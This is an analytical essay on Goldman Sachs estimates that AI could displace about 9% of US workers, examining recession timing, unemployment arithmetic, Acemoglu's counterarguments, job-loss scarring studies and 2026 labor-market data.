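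The 25% figure has limits even as an upper bound. It covers only five years, and an occupation that kept shrinking at the same rate would lose 44% of its jobs in ten years. AI could also replace workers faster than earlier technologies did. Meter readers kept their jobs until someone had installed a new device at each building, whereas a company can give AI software to a whole department at once.

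The result also depends on when Goldman starts measuring. Zhao attributes the decline of bank tellers to cash machines and mobile banking, but the number of US tellers kept growing for decades after the first cash machines appeared. Measuring the first five years after those machines arrived would have shown no decline, while starting with mobile banking gives a very different result. Weighting matters too. If Goldman took a simple average of the 25 occupations, a few thousand movie projectionists count as much as millions of cashiers.

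The study gives a sense of what 9% displacement would require, though it does not produce that estimate. If AI displaced workers only in the hardest-hit occupations and cut employment there by 25%, those occupations would have to contain 36% of all workers, about 60 million people, for total displacement to reach 9%. If the decline continued at the same rate for ten years, they would have to contain about a fifth of all workers. Reaching 9% would therefore require either severe losses across a large part of the workforce or smaller losses across almost all of it.

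### Did workers leave, or did employers stop hiring?

Briggs found that 17 of the 25 occupations shrank mainly because more people left, rather than because fewer were hired. The annual separation rate, which includes quits as well as dismissals, rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

These numbers are roughly consistent with the 25% fall in employment. If an occupation has 100,000 workers and its hires and departures normally balance, a 3.8-point rise in the separation rate and a 0.7-point fall in the hiring rate would shrink it by 4.5% a year. After five years it would have about 79,000 workers, a decline of 21%. The match is only approximate because the two averages seem to cover different groups of occupations and some of the 25 occupations were probably shrinking already.

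However, the hiring rate understates the effect on newcomers. Suppose annual hires equal 20% of the occupation's workforce. If the workforce shrinks from 100,000 to 75,000, the same rate produces 15,000 hires instead of 20,000, so a graduate looking for a job faces a quarter fewer openings.

A higher separation rate also does not prove that employers dismissed more people. Some typists may have quit because they saw no future in typing. Their departures reduced employment only because employers did not hire enough replacements.

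Goldman concludes that investors should watch AI-related layoffs for early signs of displacement, because hiring plans alone may respond too slowly. Research on AI so far suggests the opposite. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employers appear to be adjusting to AI mainly by hiring fewer young workers, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

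AI may differ from earlier technologies in this respect, but the state of the economy could also explain the contrast. A growing company can shrink its staff slowly by not replacing people who leave, while a company that is losing money may have to lay people off. The Stanford data come from a period without a recession, whereas the five-year periods in Goldman's study probably include several. If the economy does explain the contrast, layoffs could become the main form of displacement when it next weakens.

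### Why recessions matter

Briggs's main evidence on timing is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, factory machine operators and mechanics. Lichtenberg quotes Briggs as writing that this share "has remained stable during expansions but declined sharply during downturns". It fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level after any of them.

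A company's costs and incentives can explain this pattern. Suppose a manufacturer has 50 payroll and order clerks, and new software could do the work of 20 of them. While sales are strong, the company can afford the extra salaries, and a botched changeover could delay profitable orders. When sales fall, it needs to save money and has fewer orders to disrupt, so it installs the software and dismisses 20 clerks. It has no reason to rehire them when sales recover.

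Managers may also have personal reasons to wait. Lichtenberg describes an essay in which the political writer Richard Hanania lists reasons a manager might keep employees whose work AI could do, including having someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel like a bad person. Hanania presents these as limits on how efficient the economy can become. But companies can more easily afford to keep these employees when profits are high, so such reasons could delay job cuts until a recession rather than prevent them.

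The pattern does not prove that technology caused the losses. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing, which suffers in most recessions, and companies also use downturns to move work abroad. Competition from Chinese imports probably explains part of the decline after 2001. The evidence also comes from only a few recessions, and Lichtenberg does not mention the one in 1990–91. The failure of routine jobs to recover suggests a lasting change in how companies work, but it is consistent with both offshoring and automation.

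Briggs's other two methods provide additional evidence. In the industry model, a 1% productivity gain normally raises unemployment by 0.3–0.4 percentage points, but by 0.4–0.6 points when the national unemployment rate is rising. The difference doesn't have to come from extra automation, because displaced workers take longer to find work in a recession. More of them would be unemployed at any one time even if technology displaced the same number of people.

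The occupation study avoids this problem because it counts jobs instead of unemployed people. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by a further 4% over five years for each additional percentage point on the national unemployment rate. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore reduce employment in these occupations by another 12%.

Some of that loss would happen without any new technology. If the labor force stays the same size, a one-point rise in the unemployment rate means total employment falls by about 1%. The 25 occupations lost about four times as much. Part of the difference may come from the kind of work, since shipping clerks and longshoremen depend on trade, which falls in recessions. A comparison with similar occupations that technology had not affected would show how much of the 4% was due to automation.

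### Mericle and Mei on jobless growth

Two other Goldman economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, had linked AI job losses to recessions in a note of 13 October 2025. They wrote that the full effects of AI on the labor market "might not become apparent until a recession hits". Lichtenberg (2025) covered the note the next day in *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*.

The report was mainly about "jobless growth", meaning solid GDP growth with little job growth. Mericle and Mei expected this to be normal to some degree in the years ahead. They thought most economic growth would come from productivity, with help from AI, because an aging population and lower immigration would limit the number of new workers. For example, if productivity grows by 2% and the number of workers by 0.3%, GDP grows by about 2.3% with few additional jobs.

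If few people are joining the labor force, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, so jobless growth can happen without AI displacing anyone. But Mericle and Mei also saw signs of weaker demand for workers. Outside health care, employment had fallen in recent months, and managers were increasingly focused on using AI to cut labor costs. Mericle and Mei thought AI was hurting the job prospects of young technology workers, though its effect on the whole economy was still limited.

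They said recessions were important because "companies use recessions to restructure and streamline their workforce" by dismissing people in less productive areas. They thought this was especially likely after a productivity boom, when companies may have hired too many people. Their example was the recovery from the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed high and GDP recovered before employment did.

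This argument is broader than Briggs's, which focused on automation and estimated how much a weak economy increases its effects. It also applies when a company that hired too many salespeople in a boom dismisses them in a recession, even if no technology replaces them. The two notes make a stronger case together than either does alone. Although different teams wrote them, the notes are not independent, because both teams work at the same bank and rely on the same few recessions.

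Briggs's 9% displacement estimate is compatible with Mericle and Mei's skepticism that AI would cause very high unemployment, because displaced workers can find new jobs. Lichtenberg describes the estimate as "a long way" from their views, but Mericle and Mei cited the global economics team, which Briggs co-leads, as a source for their skepticism.

### Would a recession raise the 9%?

A recession could change when displacement happens without changing the total. If AI displaces 15 million workers evenly over ten years, 1.5 million lose their jobs each year. If half of those losses instead fall in two recession years, 3.75 million workers lose their jobs in each of those years and about 940,000 in each of the other eight.

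A recession could also add to the total job losses, because a struggling company might automate work that it would have left to people in a stronger economy. Briggs wrote that the "timing and extent" of disruption would probably follow the economic cycle, and that AI could amplify the cycle. The multiplier of 0.6 appears to be an average over good and bad years, so displacement could exceed the "up to 9%" estimate in a decade with unusually severe recessions.

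Goldman does not expect a recession soon. In its outlook for 2027, published on 15 November 2026, it forecasts GDP growth of 2.4%. Lichtenberg reports that the bank expects hiring and layoffs to remain low for another year before AI displacement has a larger effect "in subsequent years". That larger effect doesn't depend entirely on a recession, because displacement should also increase as more companies adopt AI.

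The link to recessions makes Goldman's estimate harder to test while the economy is growing. Even if there are few layoffs now, AI could still displace many workers later, or it might never do so. A better test will come after the next recession, when it becomes clear whether employers refill the jobs that AI can do.

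## Why would 15 million displaced workers raise unemployment by less than one point?

Displaced workers count as unemployed only while they are between jobs. The effect on the unemployment rate therefore depends on how many people lose their jobs each year and how long they take to find new ones. Fifteen million over ten years is 1.5 million a year. If each is out of work for six months, about 750,000 are unemployed at any time, or 0.45% of a labor force of 167 million. If each is out of work for a year, the number is 1.5 million, or 0.9%.

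These increases do not add up from year to year. If 125,000 workers lose their jobs each month and each takes six months to find another, the number of displaced workers out of work reaches 750,000 after six months. It then stays there, because each month 125,000 find jobs and another 125,000 lose theirs. In January 2026, Briggs and Dong forecast a *peak* increase in unemployment of about 0.6 percentage points, as Edwards reported. So when Briggs said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that the increase "in any given year" would be less than one percentage point, he did not mean that unemployment would rise by nearly a point every year, or nine points by the end.

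The rise in unemployment depends as much on how quickly jobs are lost as on how long workers search for new ones. The table shows how much 15 million job losses would raise the unemployment rate.

| Period of job losses | Job losses a year | Six-month searches | One-year searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.5 million | 0.45 points | 0.9 points |
| Five years | 3 million | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
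| Three years | 5 million | 1.5 points | 3 points |

If the displacement takes ten years, the rise in unemployment stays under Briggs's limit of one point as long as the average job search lasts less than about 13 months. If it takes three years, searches would have to average less than four months. They would probably take longer than usual, because more displaced workers would be competing for the same vacancies.

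Job losses are also unlikely to come at an even pace if companies automate mostly in recessions, as Briggs found. If half of the 15 million losses fell in two recession years and displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, unemployment would be about 1.1 points higher in those years, on top of the recession's own effect.

The average job search can be short even when some searches are very long. Suppose nine in ten displaced workers find a job in three months and the tenth takes three years. The average is 6.3 months, so unemployment still rises by only about half a point. But more than half of the displaced workers unemployed at any moment would be in the middle of a three-year search.

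The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Lichtenberg cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, but only 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and older. The rest were still looking, had retired or had given up. If a quarter of the workers displaced by AI left the labor force as soon as they lost their jobs, the 0.45-point increase would shrink to about 0.34 points, even though 3.75 million people would have stopped working by the end of the decade.

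### The January 2026 scenarios

Briggs and Dong's January report gave three scenarios for peak unemployment, which AEI summarized. The middle number in the last column was converted from percentage points.

| Scenario | Peak rise in unemployment | Additional unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption over about ten years | 0.6 points | 1 million |
| Faster adoption, or AI that displaces more labor than past technologies | 1.2 points | 2 million |
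| The adverse cases combined | 2.4 points | 4 million |

Each figure is double the one before. Briggs and Dong may have halved the adoption period in one case and doubled the displacement in the other, then done both. If so, 12–14% of workers lose their jobs in about five years in the worst case. Doubling the pace of displacement exactly doubles unemployment only if job searches take no longer when more people are looking, so the adverse scenarios are probably too mild.

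Goldman later raised its displacement estimate from 6–7% to 9% because it changed what it counts, so the increase is no reason to raise these scenarios in proportion. If 1.5 million workers lose their jobs each year, one million extra unemployed people at any given time would mean an average job search of eight months.

In March 2026, Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, gave a looser version of the same forecast in Goldman Sachs' *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026). He said the US could lose one or two million jobs a year, "maybe more", but that he did not expect a job apocalypse. If two million people lost their jobs each year and took six months to find new ones, the unemployment rate would also rise by 0.6 points. The same month, Briggs told Goldman Sachs that the effects would be "much larger" if the job losses came early in the transition.

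### Can employers create enough jobs?

This arithmetic assumes that displaced workers find jobs after six months or a year. If one of them takes a job that someone else would have got, that other person is out of work instead. To absorb everyone, the economy needs to create 1.5 million more jobs each year than it otherwise would have.

Briggs argues that displacing 15 million workers would be a small change in a very active labor market. Employers create around 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million, so creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million in ten years. He calls this "more than enough", although it equals the number of workers he expects AI to displace.

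The 5% looks small because it is a share of all job creation, most of which only replaces jobs that disappear. On Briggs's figures, net growth is one million jobs a year. Unless job creation sped up, another 1.5 million losses a year would turn that growth into a decline of 500,000. Many of the 30 million new jobs are also much like the ones that disappeared. A cook whose restaurant closes can move to one that has just opened, but a claims processor whose whole occupation is shrinking will have a harder time finding a new job.

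Job creation also has to speed up in time. If it sped up two years after the losses began, the shortage would reach three million jobs, or 1.8% of the labor force. If all the losses came within three years, job creation would have to increase by 17%. Briggs said on the podcast that the bigger question was whether job creation would pick up fast enough.

He has given examples of where the new jobs could come from. Companies will need people who know how to work with AI, and medical advances could create new specialties, as they have before. Higher incomes could also increase spending on services such as tutoring and pet care. AEI adds that lower costs let companies serve more customers, which can require more staff.

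These mechanisms are plausible, but the new jobs that Goldman can already count are few compared with 15 million. Goldman analyst Evan Tylenda expects growing demand for electricity to require about 500,000 net new US jobs by 2030. Even if displaced workers took all of them, those jobs would employ only about 3% of the 15 million. Tylenda also warns that office workers may be poorly suited to the jobs where workers are most needed. These include skilled technical jobs, such as electrician and lineworker, and low-paid jobs in fast food, cleaning and home health care.

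Briggs and Dong note that more than 6 million Americans work in computer-related occupations that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago. Another 8 to 9 million have jobs that depend on the gig economy, e-commerce, content creation or video games. Those roughly 15 million jobs, about as many as Briggs expects AI to displace, took decades to appear. Displaced workers don't all need a new kind of job, though, since older occupations such as nursing can grow too.

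### What does the 85% figure show?

Briggs's main historical evidence is that new positions created by technology account for about 85% of US job growth over the last 80 years. This figure appears to come from a simpler one that he and Dong used in January, that 60% of workers are in occupations that didn't exist 85 years ago.

About 47.5 million Americans had jobs in 1940, and 162.3 million did in June 2026, an increase of 114.8 million. Sixty percent of today's workers, or 97.4 million people, are in occupations that are new since 1940, a number equal to 85% of the increase. These figures don't show why those occupations appeared or how workers who lost older jobs fared.

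The 60% comes from research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who looked for job titles added to the Census Bureau's lists since 1940. Many of the new titles are specialties within older lines of work. The researchers found that changes in demand, as well as technology, can create new work. Goldman's own examples include pet care, nail salons and athletic coaching, which it says were technologically possible before they became common. Crediting technology with the full 85% therefore overstates its role, although it can contribute indirectly by raising incomes.

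Eighty years is also about two working lives, so many of the people who took the new jobs were not yet born when the old ones disappeared. The fall in farm employment is a limited guide to AI for the same reason. Edwards quotes Tom Lee, head of research at the investment research firm Fundstrat, who credits frozen food with reducing farm labor from 40% of the workforce to 2% while other jobs grew. That decline took most of the 20th century, so many farmers could keep working until they retired while their children went into other jobs. A shift between generations would not help a customer service agent who loses a job at 45.

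The long record shows that new kinds of work can replace old ones on a very large scale, but whether they will again depends on what AI can do. Briggs and Dong expect any rise in unemployment to be temporary "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage in certain aspects of production". According to AEI, they are considering AI that automates specific tasks inside companies, rather than systems that can replace people in every kind of work. Companies now use agents that complete long projects with little supervision, so this assumption is less secure than it was when Goldman began the series.

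Even if AI could do everything, some people might still find work, because companies would use limited computing power where it was most valuable. But wages could fall a long way. If an AI system could write a report for $20, a person who took two hours to write it could charge only about $10 an hour. So everyone can have a job even if displaced workers earn far less than they used to.

### Acemoglu's reply

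Acemoglu accepts that much of the job growth since 1940 came from new tasks and occupations. But he warns that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction, and he bases this on how uneven that growth was. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, creation outpaced destruction and wages rose even faster than productivity. Since the late 1970s, creation has mostly lagged behind destruction, and wages for workers without college degrees have stagnated or fallen.

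An 80-year average combines these two periods, so it doesn't show the difference between them. The unemployment rate can also obscure the difference, because it excludes men who stopped looking for work. The rate was about 4% in 2000, two decades into the period of weaker job creation.

The same problem affects Hatzius's longer-term forecast. In Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), he guessed that unemployment in ten years would be close to the current 4.1%. He could be right even if millions of displaced workers had left the labor force, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The share of adults with jobs, adjusted for population aging, would be a better test of whether the economy had reabsorbed them.

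Acemoglu forecasts net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years, or 3.3 to 6.7 million out of 167 million workers. Briggs's 9% is for gross displacement over ten years.

Suppose AI follows Briggs's path and eliminates 4.5% of jobs in the first five years. If employers create enough additional jobs to replace them all, the net loss is zero, as Briggs expects in the long run. If they replace only half, the net loss is 2.25%, close to the lower end of Acemoglu's range. The two economists could therefore agree on how many people AI will displace and still disagree on the net loss of jobs.

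Goldman and Acemoglu would still expect different unemployment rates. If employment fell by 2–4% and nobody left the labor force, unemployment would rise by roughly 2–4 points, far more than the 0.6 points in Goldman's baseline. The increase would be smaller if, as Acemoglu expects, some people leave the labor force when their wages fall.

He sees customer service and back-office work as the most vulnerable, and estimates that they employ eight or nine million Americans. Even if AI eliminated all of those jobs, it would have to displace workers in many other occupations to reach Briggs's estimate of 15 million. Acemoglu thinks it could, and expects larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces workers. He called the combination of AI with robotics the biggest wildcard, since physical tasks make up about half of US work.

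Acemoglu also expects AI to hurt people whose own jobs it cannot do. If it replaces well-paid employees, many of them will take jobs that would otherwise have gone to lower-paid workers. An accountant who takes a bookkeeping job counts as reabsorbed, even if a bookkeeper is unemployed as a result.

### What displaced workers lose

Two Goldman studies from 2026 show that the harm from losing a job continues after a worker finds another one. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published the first on 6 April, and Mei published the second on 29 October.

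| | April study | October study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for decades | Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey held every two years |
| People | More than 20,000, born in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s | More than 15,000 who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025 |
| Job losses of interest | Those in occupations that technology had disrupted since 1980 | Those in AI-exposed jobs since 2025 |
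| Extra time to find a job | About one month | About one month |

For the April study, Mei and Rindels identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most steeply in each decade. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never lost a job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that workers from disrupted occupations lost over 3% more in real pay when they found new jobs than other displaced workers did. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that the other displaced workers' loss was negligible.

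In the ten years after workers lost their jobs to technology, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Suppose three people each earn $60,000, and the one who keeps her job sees her real earnings rise 20% over the decade, to $72,000. A worker displaced for some other reason would earn about $69,000, and one displaced by technology about $66,000. Half of the $6,000 gap comes from losing a job at all, and the other half from losing one in an occupation that technology has disrupted.

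Mei and Rindels attribute the extra loss mainly to "occupational downgrading". The technology that eliminated the old job also made the worker's skills less valuable, so displaced workers often moved into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with people. Workers displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

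The comparison with other displaced workers is more reliable than the one with people who never lost a job. Someone who avoids layoffs for decades may have stronger skills or work for a more stable company, and would probably have earned more anyway. Mei and Rindels also classified job losses by occupation, so a typist whose employer went bankrupt would count as displaced by technology even if the bankruptcy had nothing to do with word processors.

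The losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupations more easily. Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing their job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and a 10-point lower chance of becoming unemployed again. The training did not necessarily cause these differences, because people who enroll may be more motivated or have more savings to live on. A recession added about three weeks to the extra time that technology-displaced workers spent looking for a job. It also widened the gap in their risk of leaving the labor force by five percentage points.

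In October, Mei found early signs of the same pattern among workers from AI-exposed jobs. They searched for about a month longer than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. The extra search time was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and older and three weeks for younger ones. Younger workers also went through fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work.

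These results are less certain than April's. The survey was in January 2026, so few if any of the people who lost jobs in 2025 had reached the one-year mark. Mei may have counted by calendar year or used a model to estimate the rest. The study also tracks people who lost AI-exposed jobs without establishing that AI caused the losses. AEI cites research finding that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so longer job searches could partly reflect a slump in technology hiring.

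Pay after reemployment has also worsened for displaced workers in general. Among people who lost full-time jobs they had held for at least three years and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. These figures cover job losses from every cause, so they provide little evidence about AI's effects, but they suggest that workers displaced now face a harder job market than those displaced a few years ago.

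If 1.5 million workers are displaced each year, an extra month of searching adds about 125,000 unemployed people and raises the unemployment rate by only 0.07 points. Repeated job losses could raise it more. Many workers in the October study found new jobs that were also exposed to AI, and workers in the earlier data remained more likely to become unemployed again. If one in five displaced workers later spent another six months out of work, the increase in unemployment would be 0.54 points instead of 0.45.

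## Does the 2026 labor market show displacement on this scale?

Displacing 15 million workers over ten years would mean about 125,000 a month on average. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Labor Department data reported by Lichtenberg. If every displaced worker were laid off, AI would account for about one in 13 layoffs.

No estimate for 2026 comes close to 125,000 a month. The forecast could still be right, because losses should be below average while few businesses use AI, and Briggs did not say when the ten years begin. Most of the estimates also measure something other than displacement.

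### Goldman's monthly estimates

Elsie Peng's estimate from April 2026 is the most detailed. Peng used Goldman's displacement score and the International Monetary Fund index to separate occupations in which AI replaces workers from those in which it assists them. According to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), for example, customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers do less structured work and often have to visit sites. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors had the highest risk of replacement. Judges, education workers and construction managers were among those AI was most likely to help.

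Peng then used a regression to estimate how employment growth varied with these scores. Suppose employment grows by 2% in occupations that AI cannot replace and by 1% in otherwise similar occupations that it can. The regression attributes the one-point difference to AI, and adding up such differences across all occupations gives a national total. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, Peng estimated that over the previous year AI eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 by assisting them, for a net loss of 16,000.

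The same study found that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026) breaks this into a rise of 0.16 points from AI replacing workers and a fall of 0.06 points from AI assisting them. These are probably the same results in another form, since 25,000 jobs a month for a year is 0.18% of the labor force and 9,000 a month is 0.06%. In a similar analysis, Morgan Stanley put the effect at 0.1 points at most.

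Peng thought the true loss was probably smaller, because the method does not fully capture hiring for data-center construction or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. A regression's estimate of AI's effect can also include job losses from anything else that hurt the same occupations, such as higher interest rates.

Goldman based its later estimates on industries instead of occupations. In their AI Adoption Tracker in late May, Dong and Briggs put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month (covered in Lichtenberg 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). The table compares that estimate with Peng's result, Briggs's remark on the podcast and the October note.

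| Date | Jobs a month | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 16,000 | Net loss across all occupations over the previous year | Lichtenberg |
| May 2026 | 11,000 | Net loss in industries affected by AI | Lichtenberg |
| June 2026 | 10,000–15,000 | Drag on job growth in sectors such as technology, management consulting and graphic design | Goldman Sachs |
| October 2026 | 10,000 | Shortfall from the long-run trend in the most exposed industries, apparently a monthly average over three months | 赵 |

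The drop from 16,000 to 11,000 is weak evidence that AI's effect was shrinking. The change from occupations to industries may explain the drop better than data-center construction, to which Lichtenberg attributes it. Data-center construction was adding about 9,000 jobs a month, but the 11,000 covers industries AI has affected, which would not normally include construction. The October note also treated construction jobs as a separate gain that largely canceled the 10,000 shortfall.

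Dong and Briggs estimated that by December data centers had lifted construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Six months earlier the figure was 212,000, so the gain averaged about 18,000 jobs a month, more than any of the losses in the table. Most of this work ends when the building is finished. The American Edge Project estimates that the boom will create nearly seven temporary construction jobs for each permanent job running a data center. The construction jobs also do not reduce the 9%, which counts workers who lose their jobs even if others gain new ones.

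### Net losses and gross displacement

If AI leads some insurers to eliminate 1,000 claims jobs in a month, while other insurers add 600 and design firms that use AI hire 300 more designers, the net loss is 100 jobs even though 1,000 people have been displaced. Goldman's 9% estimate includes everyone displaced, while its monthly estimates are closer to the net loss. If Briggs is right that the economy will eventually create enough jobs for everyone, the net loss could fall to zero while AI displaced 125,000 workers a month.

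Peng's 25,000 is closer to a count of displacement because it leaves out the gains in occupations that AI assists. In the example, it would correspond to the 400 claims jobs lost on balance. But it also includes jobs that disappeared because employers stopped hiring, which displaces nobody. It could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people AI displaced.

Layoffs and unemployment claims, which are gross measures, were very low in 2026. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. If 125,000 displaced workers a month all filed claims, they would add about 29,000 a week. The data could hide an increase of that size, because weekly claims had fallen by 28,000 from a year earlier and many people who lose jobs never file. But other layoffs would then have to be even rarer than the record low suggests, so AI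 is probably not yet displacing workers at the full rate of 125,000 a month.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month, or 4% of the 125,000 benchmark. Companies attributed 21,900 layoffs to AI in April 2026, then the highest month in Goldman's records, but only about 1,200 in October. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May and 1,265 in October. The May figure was about 40% of all the cuts employers announced that month, but less than a third of the benchmark.

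Both tallies miss companies that shrink without an announcement, for example by not replacing people who quit. They also include layoffs that AI may not have caused. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that investors reward stories about cutting costs, which creates "a strong incentive for firms to frame efficiency programs as AI-driven". Some companies may also dismiss workers to pay for AI, without software taking over their work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that even where AI was not replacing the jobs, it was replacing the money for them.

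The count of layoffs attributed to AI probably fell at least partly because companies changed how they explained them, since AI did not become less capable between May and October and more businesses adopted it. Such explanations are a poor measure of displacement, whether the count rises or falls. Dong wrote in the December tracker that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months", as Wilkins reports, even though the layoff count was near its low for the year. The tracker's stronger evidence was weak employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

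Surveys of employers also suggest that AI layoffs remained uncommon, according to a post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The surveyed firms mainly responded to AI by retraining employees, though some had cut back on hiring and others had hired people to help them use the technology.

### Entry-level workers

On 19 August 2026, Goldman published a study of AI's effects on labor markets in several countries. It found that since the second half of 2022, job openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI, and that the effects were stronger for entry-level workers. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* reports that employment in US call centers was 39% below its trend, compared with 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Despite these large gaps, Goldman concluded that the effects were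 "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare employment in occupations with different levels of AI exposure through June 2026. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. For example, if their employment had grown from 100,000 to 110,000 in less exposed jobs, it would have fallen from 100,000 to about 89,000 in exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

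The gap is a serious problem for people starting their careers, but much of it may not be displacement. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falls quickly when companies stop hiring, because some workers turn 26 each year and no new graduates replace them. Goldman's 9% excludes graduates who never get a first job. If AI mainly closed off entry-level jobs, it could therefore hurt young people while displacing few workers.

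Economists at the New York Fed doubt that AI is the main cause of even the weak entry-level job market. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that ads for junior and senior positions in occupations highly exposed to AI had moved roughly in parallel. Another post, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), estimated that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates, because managers find it harder to train new employees from a distance.

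Many of the office jobs that AI can do can also be done remotely, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Remote work better explains why the gap appeared than why it grew, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening after they first reported it in August 2025, when remote work was already common.

### Industries that use AI more

Goldman has also compared unemployment across industries with different rates of AI adoption. In late May, Dong and Briggs found only a slight relationship, and only for workers under 30. By October, service industries with more AI adoption had higher unemployment overall, and the relationship was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to arise by chance alone. Job growth in those industries was slightly weaker, but not significantly so. In December, Goldman again found higher unemployment and weaker job growth where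 adoption was higher, and Lichtenberg reports that Goldman called the relationship significant.

The new result is a change from August 2025, when Briggs and Dong found no significant relationship between AI exposure and unemployment. But it does not establish that AI is the cause. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic, and unemployment there might reflect a reversal of that hiring. Falling sales might also lead an industry both to cut jobs and to adopt AI to save money. A better test would be to follow the same industries over time and check whether unemployment rises after they adopt AI.

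### Did exposed jobs weaken before ChatGPT?

Several studies have found that the decline in exposed occupations started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. New York Fed economists compared job postings in occupations with high and low exposure. Postings for the two groups began to diverge before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, did not diverge faster afterward, and stopped diverging after 2023. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found a similarly early decline using the *Canaries* study's definition of exposure. It also noted that in late 2023 fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI in the next six months to produce goods or services.

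*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in each occupation would claim benefits. That risk is usually 20–80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022. Frank and colleagues found that the change followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising eight months before ChatGPT's release. AI exposure appeared to have a large effect after the release when they left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant when they included them.

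This is a serious problem for studies that date AI's effects from November 2022, and it makes the regression behind Peng's figure of 16,000 less convincing. Goldman's comparisons of current employment with earlier trends have a related weakness, because a slump caused by interest rates would also put an industry below trend.

The evidence on what has happened since is weaker. The unemployment records end in October 2025, eight months before the latest payroll data in the *Canaries* study. High interest rates and the spread of AI overlapped for much of the period, so their effects are hard to separate. Frank and colleagues point out that AI models have improved continuously, so no single release date divides the time before AI from the time after it. For the same reason, the lack of a sudden change in 2022 is weak evidence about the effects of the much more capable models of 2026.

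Peng and Ronnie Walker, another Goldman economist, offered a different explanation for the mild effects so far. They estimated in May 2026 that the office occupations most exposed to AI had about 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019. According to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs says AI job-loss fears are overblown*, they argued that AI had arrived during a labor shortage in those occupations, so employers could withdraw vacancies they had struggled to fill without displacing anyone. If they are right, further reductions are more likely to affect people who already have jobs.

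### How much is still to come?

Goldman attributes the small effect mainly to businesses having barely begun to use AI. In its October note, it argued that even the 23% adoption rate among US establishments overstated how much work they had automated, since most had not introduced AI everywhere they could. By December the share was 25.0%, up from 19.5% in the late-May tracker, and 28.2% expected to use AI within six months. Goldman also expects companies to delay many of the job cuts until a recession.

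The 25% is the share of workplaces using AI, not the share of workers. Lichtenberg reports that over half of workplaces with more than 250 staff plan to be using AI in six months, while adoption growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten. The share of Americans who work somewhere that uses AI is therefore probably well above 25%. Adoption may have less room to grow than Goldman's figure implies, although a company that uses AI to summarize meetings could still use it for much more.

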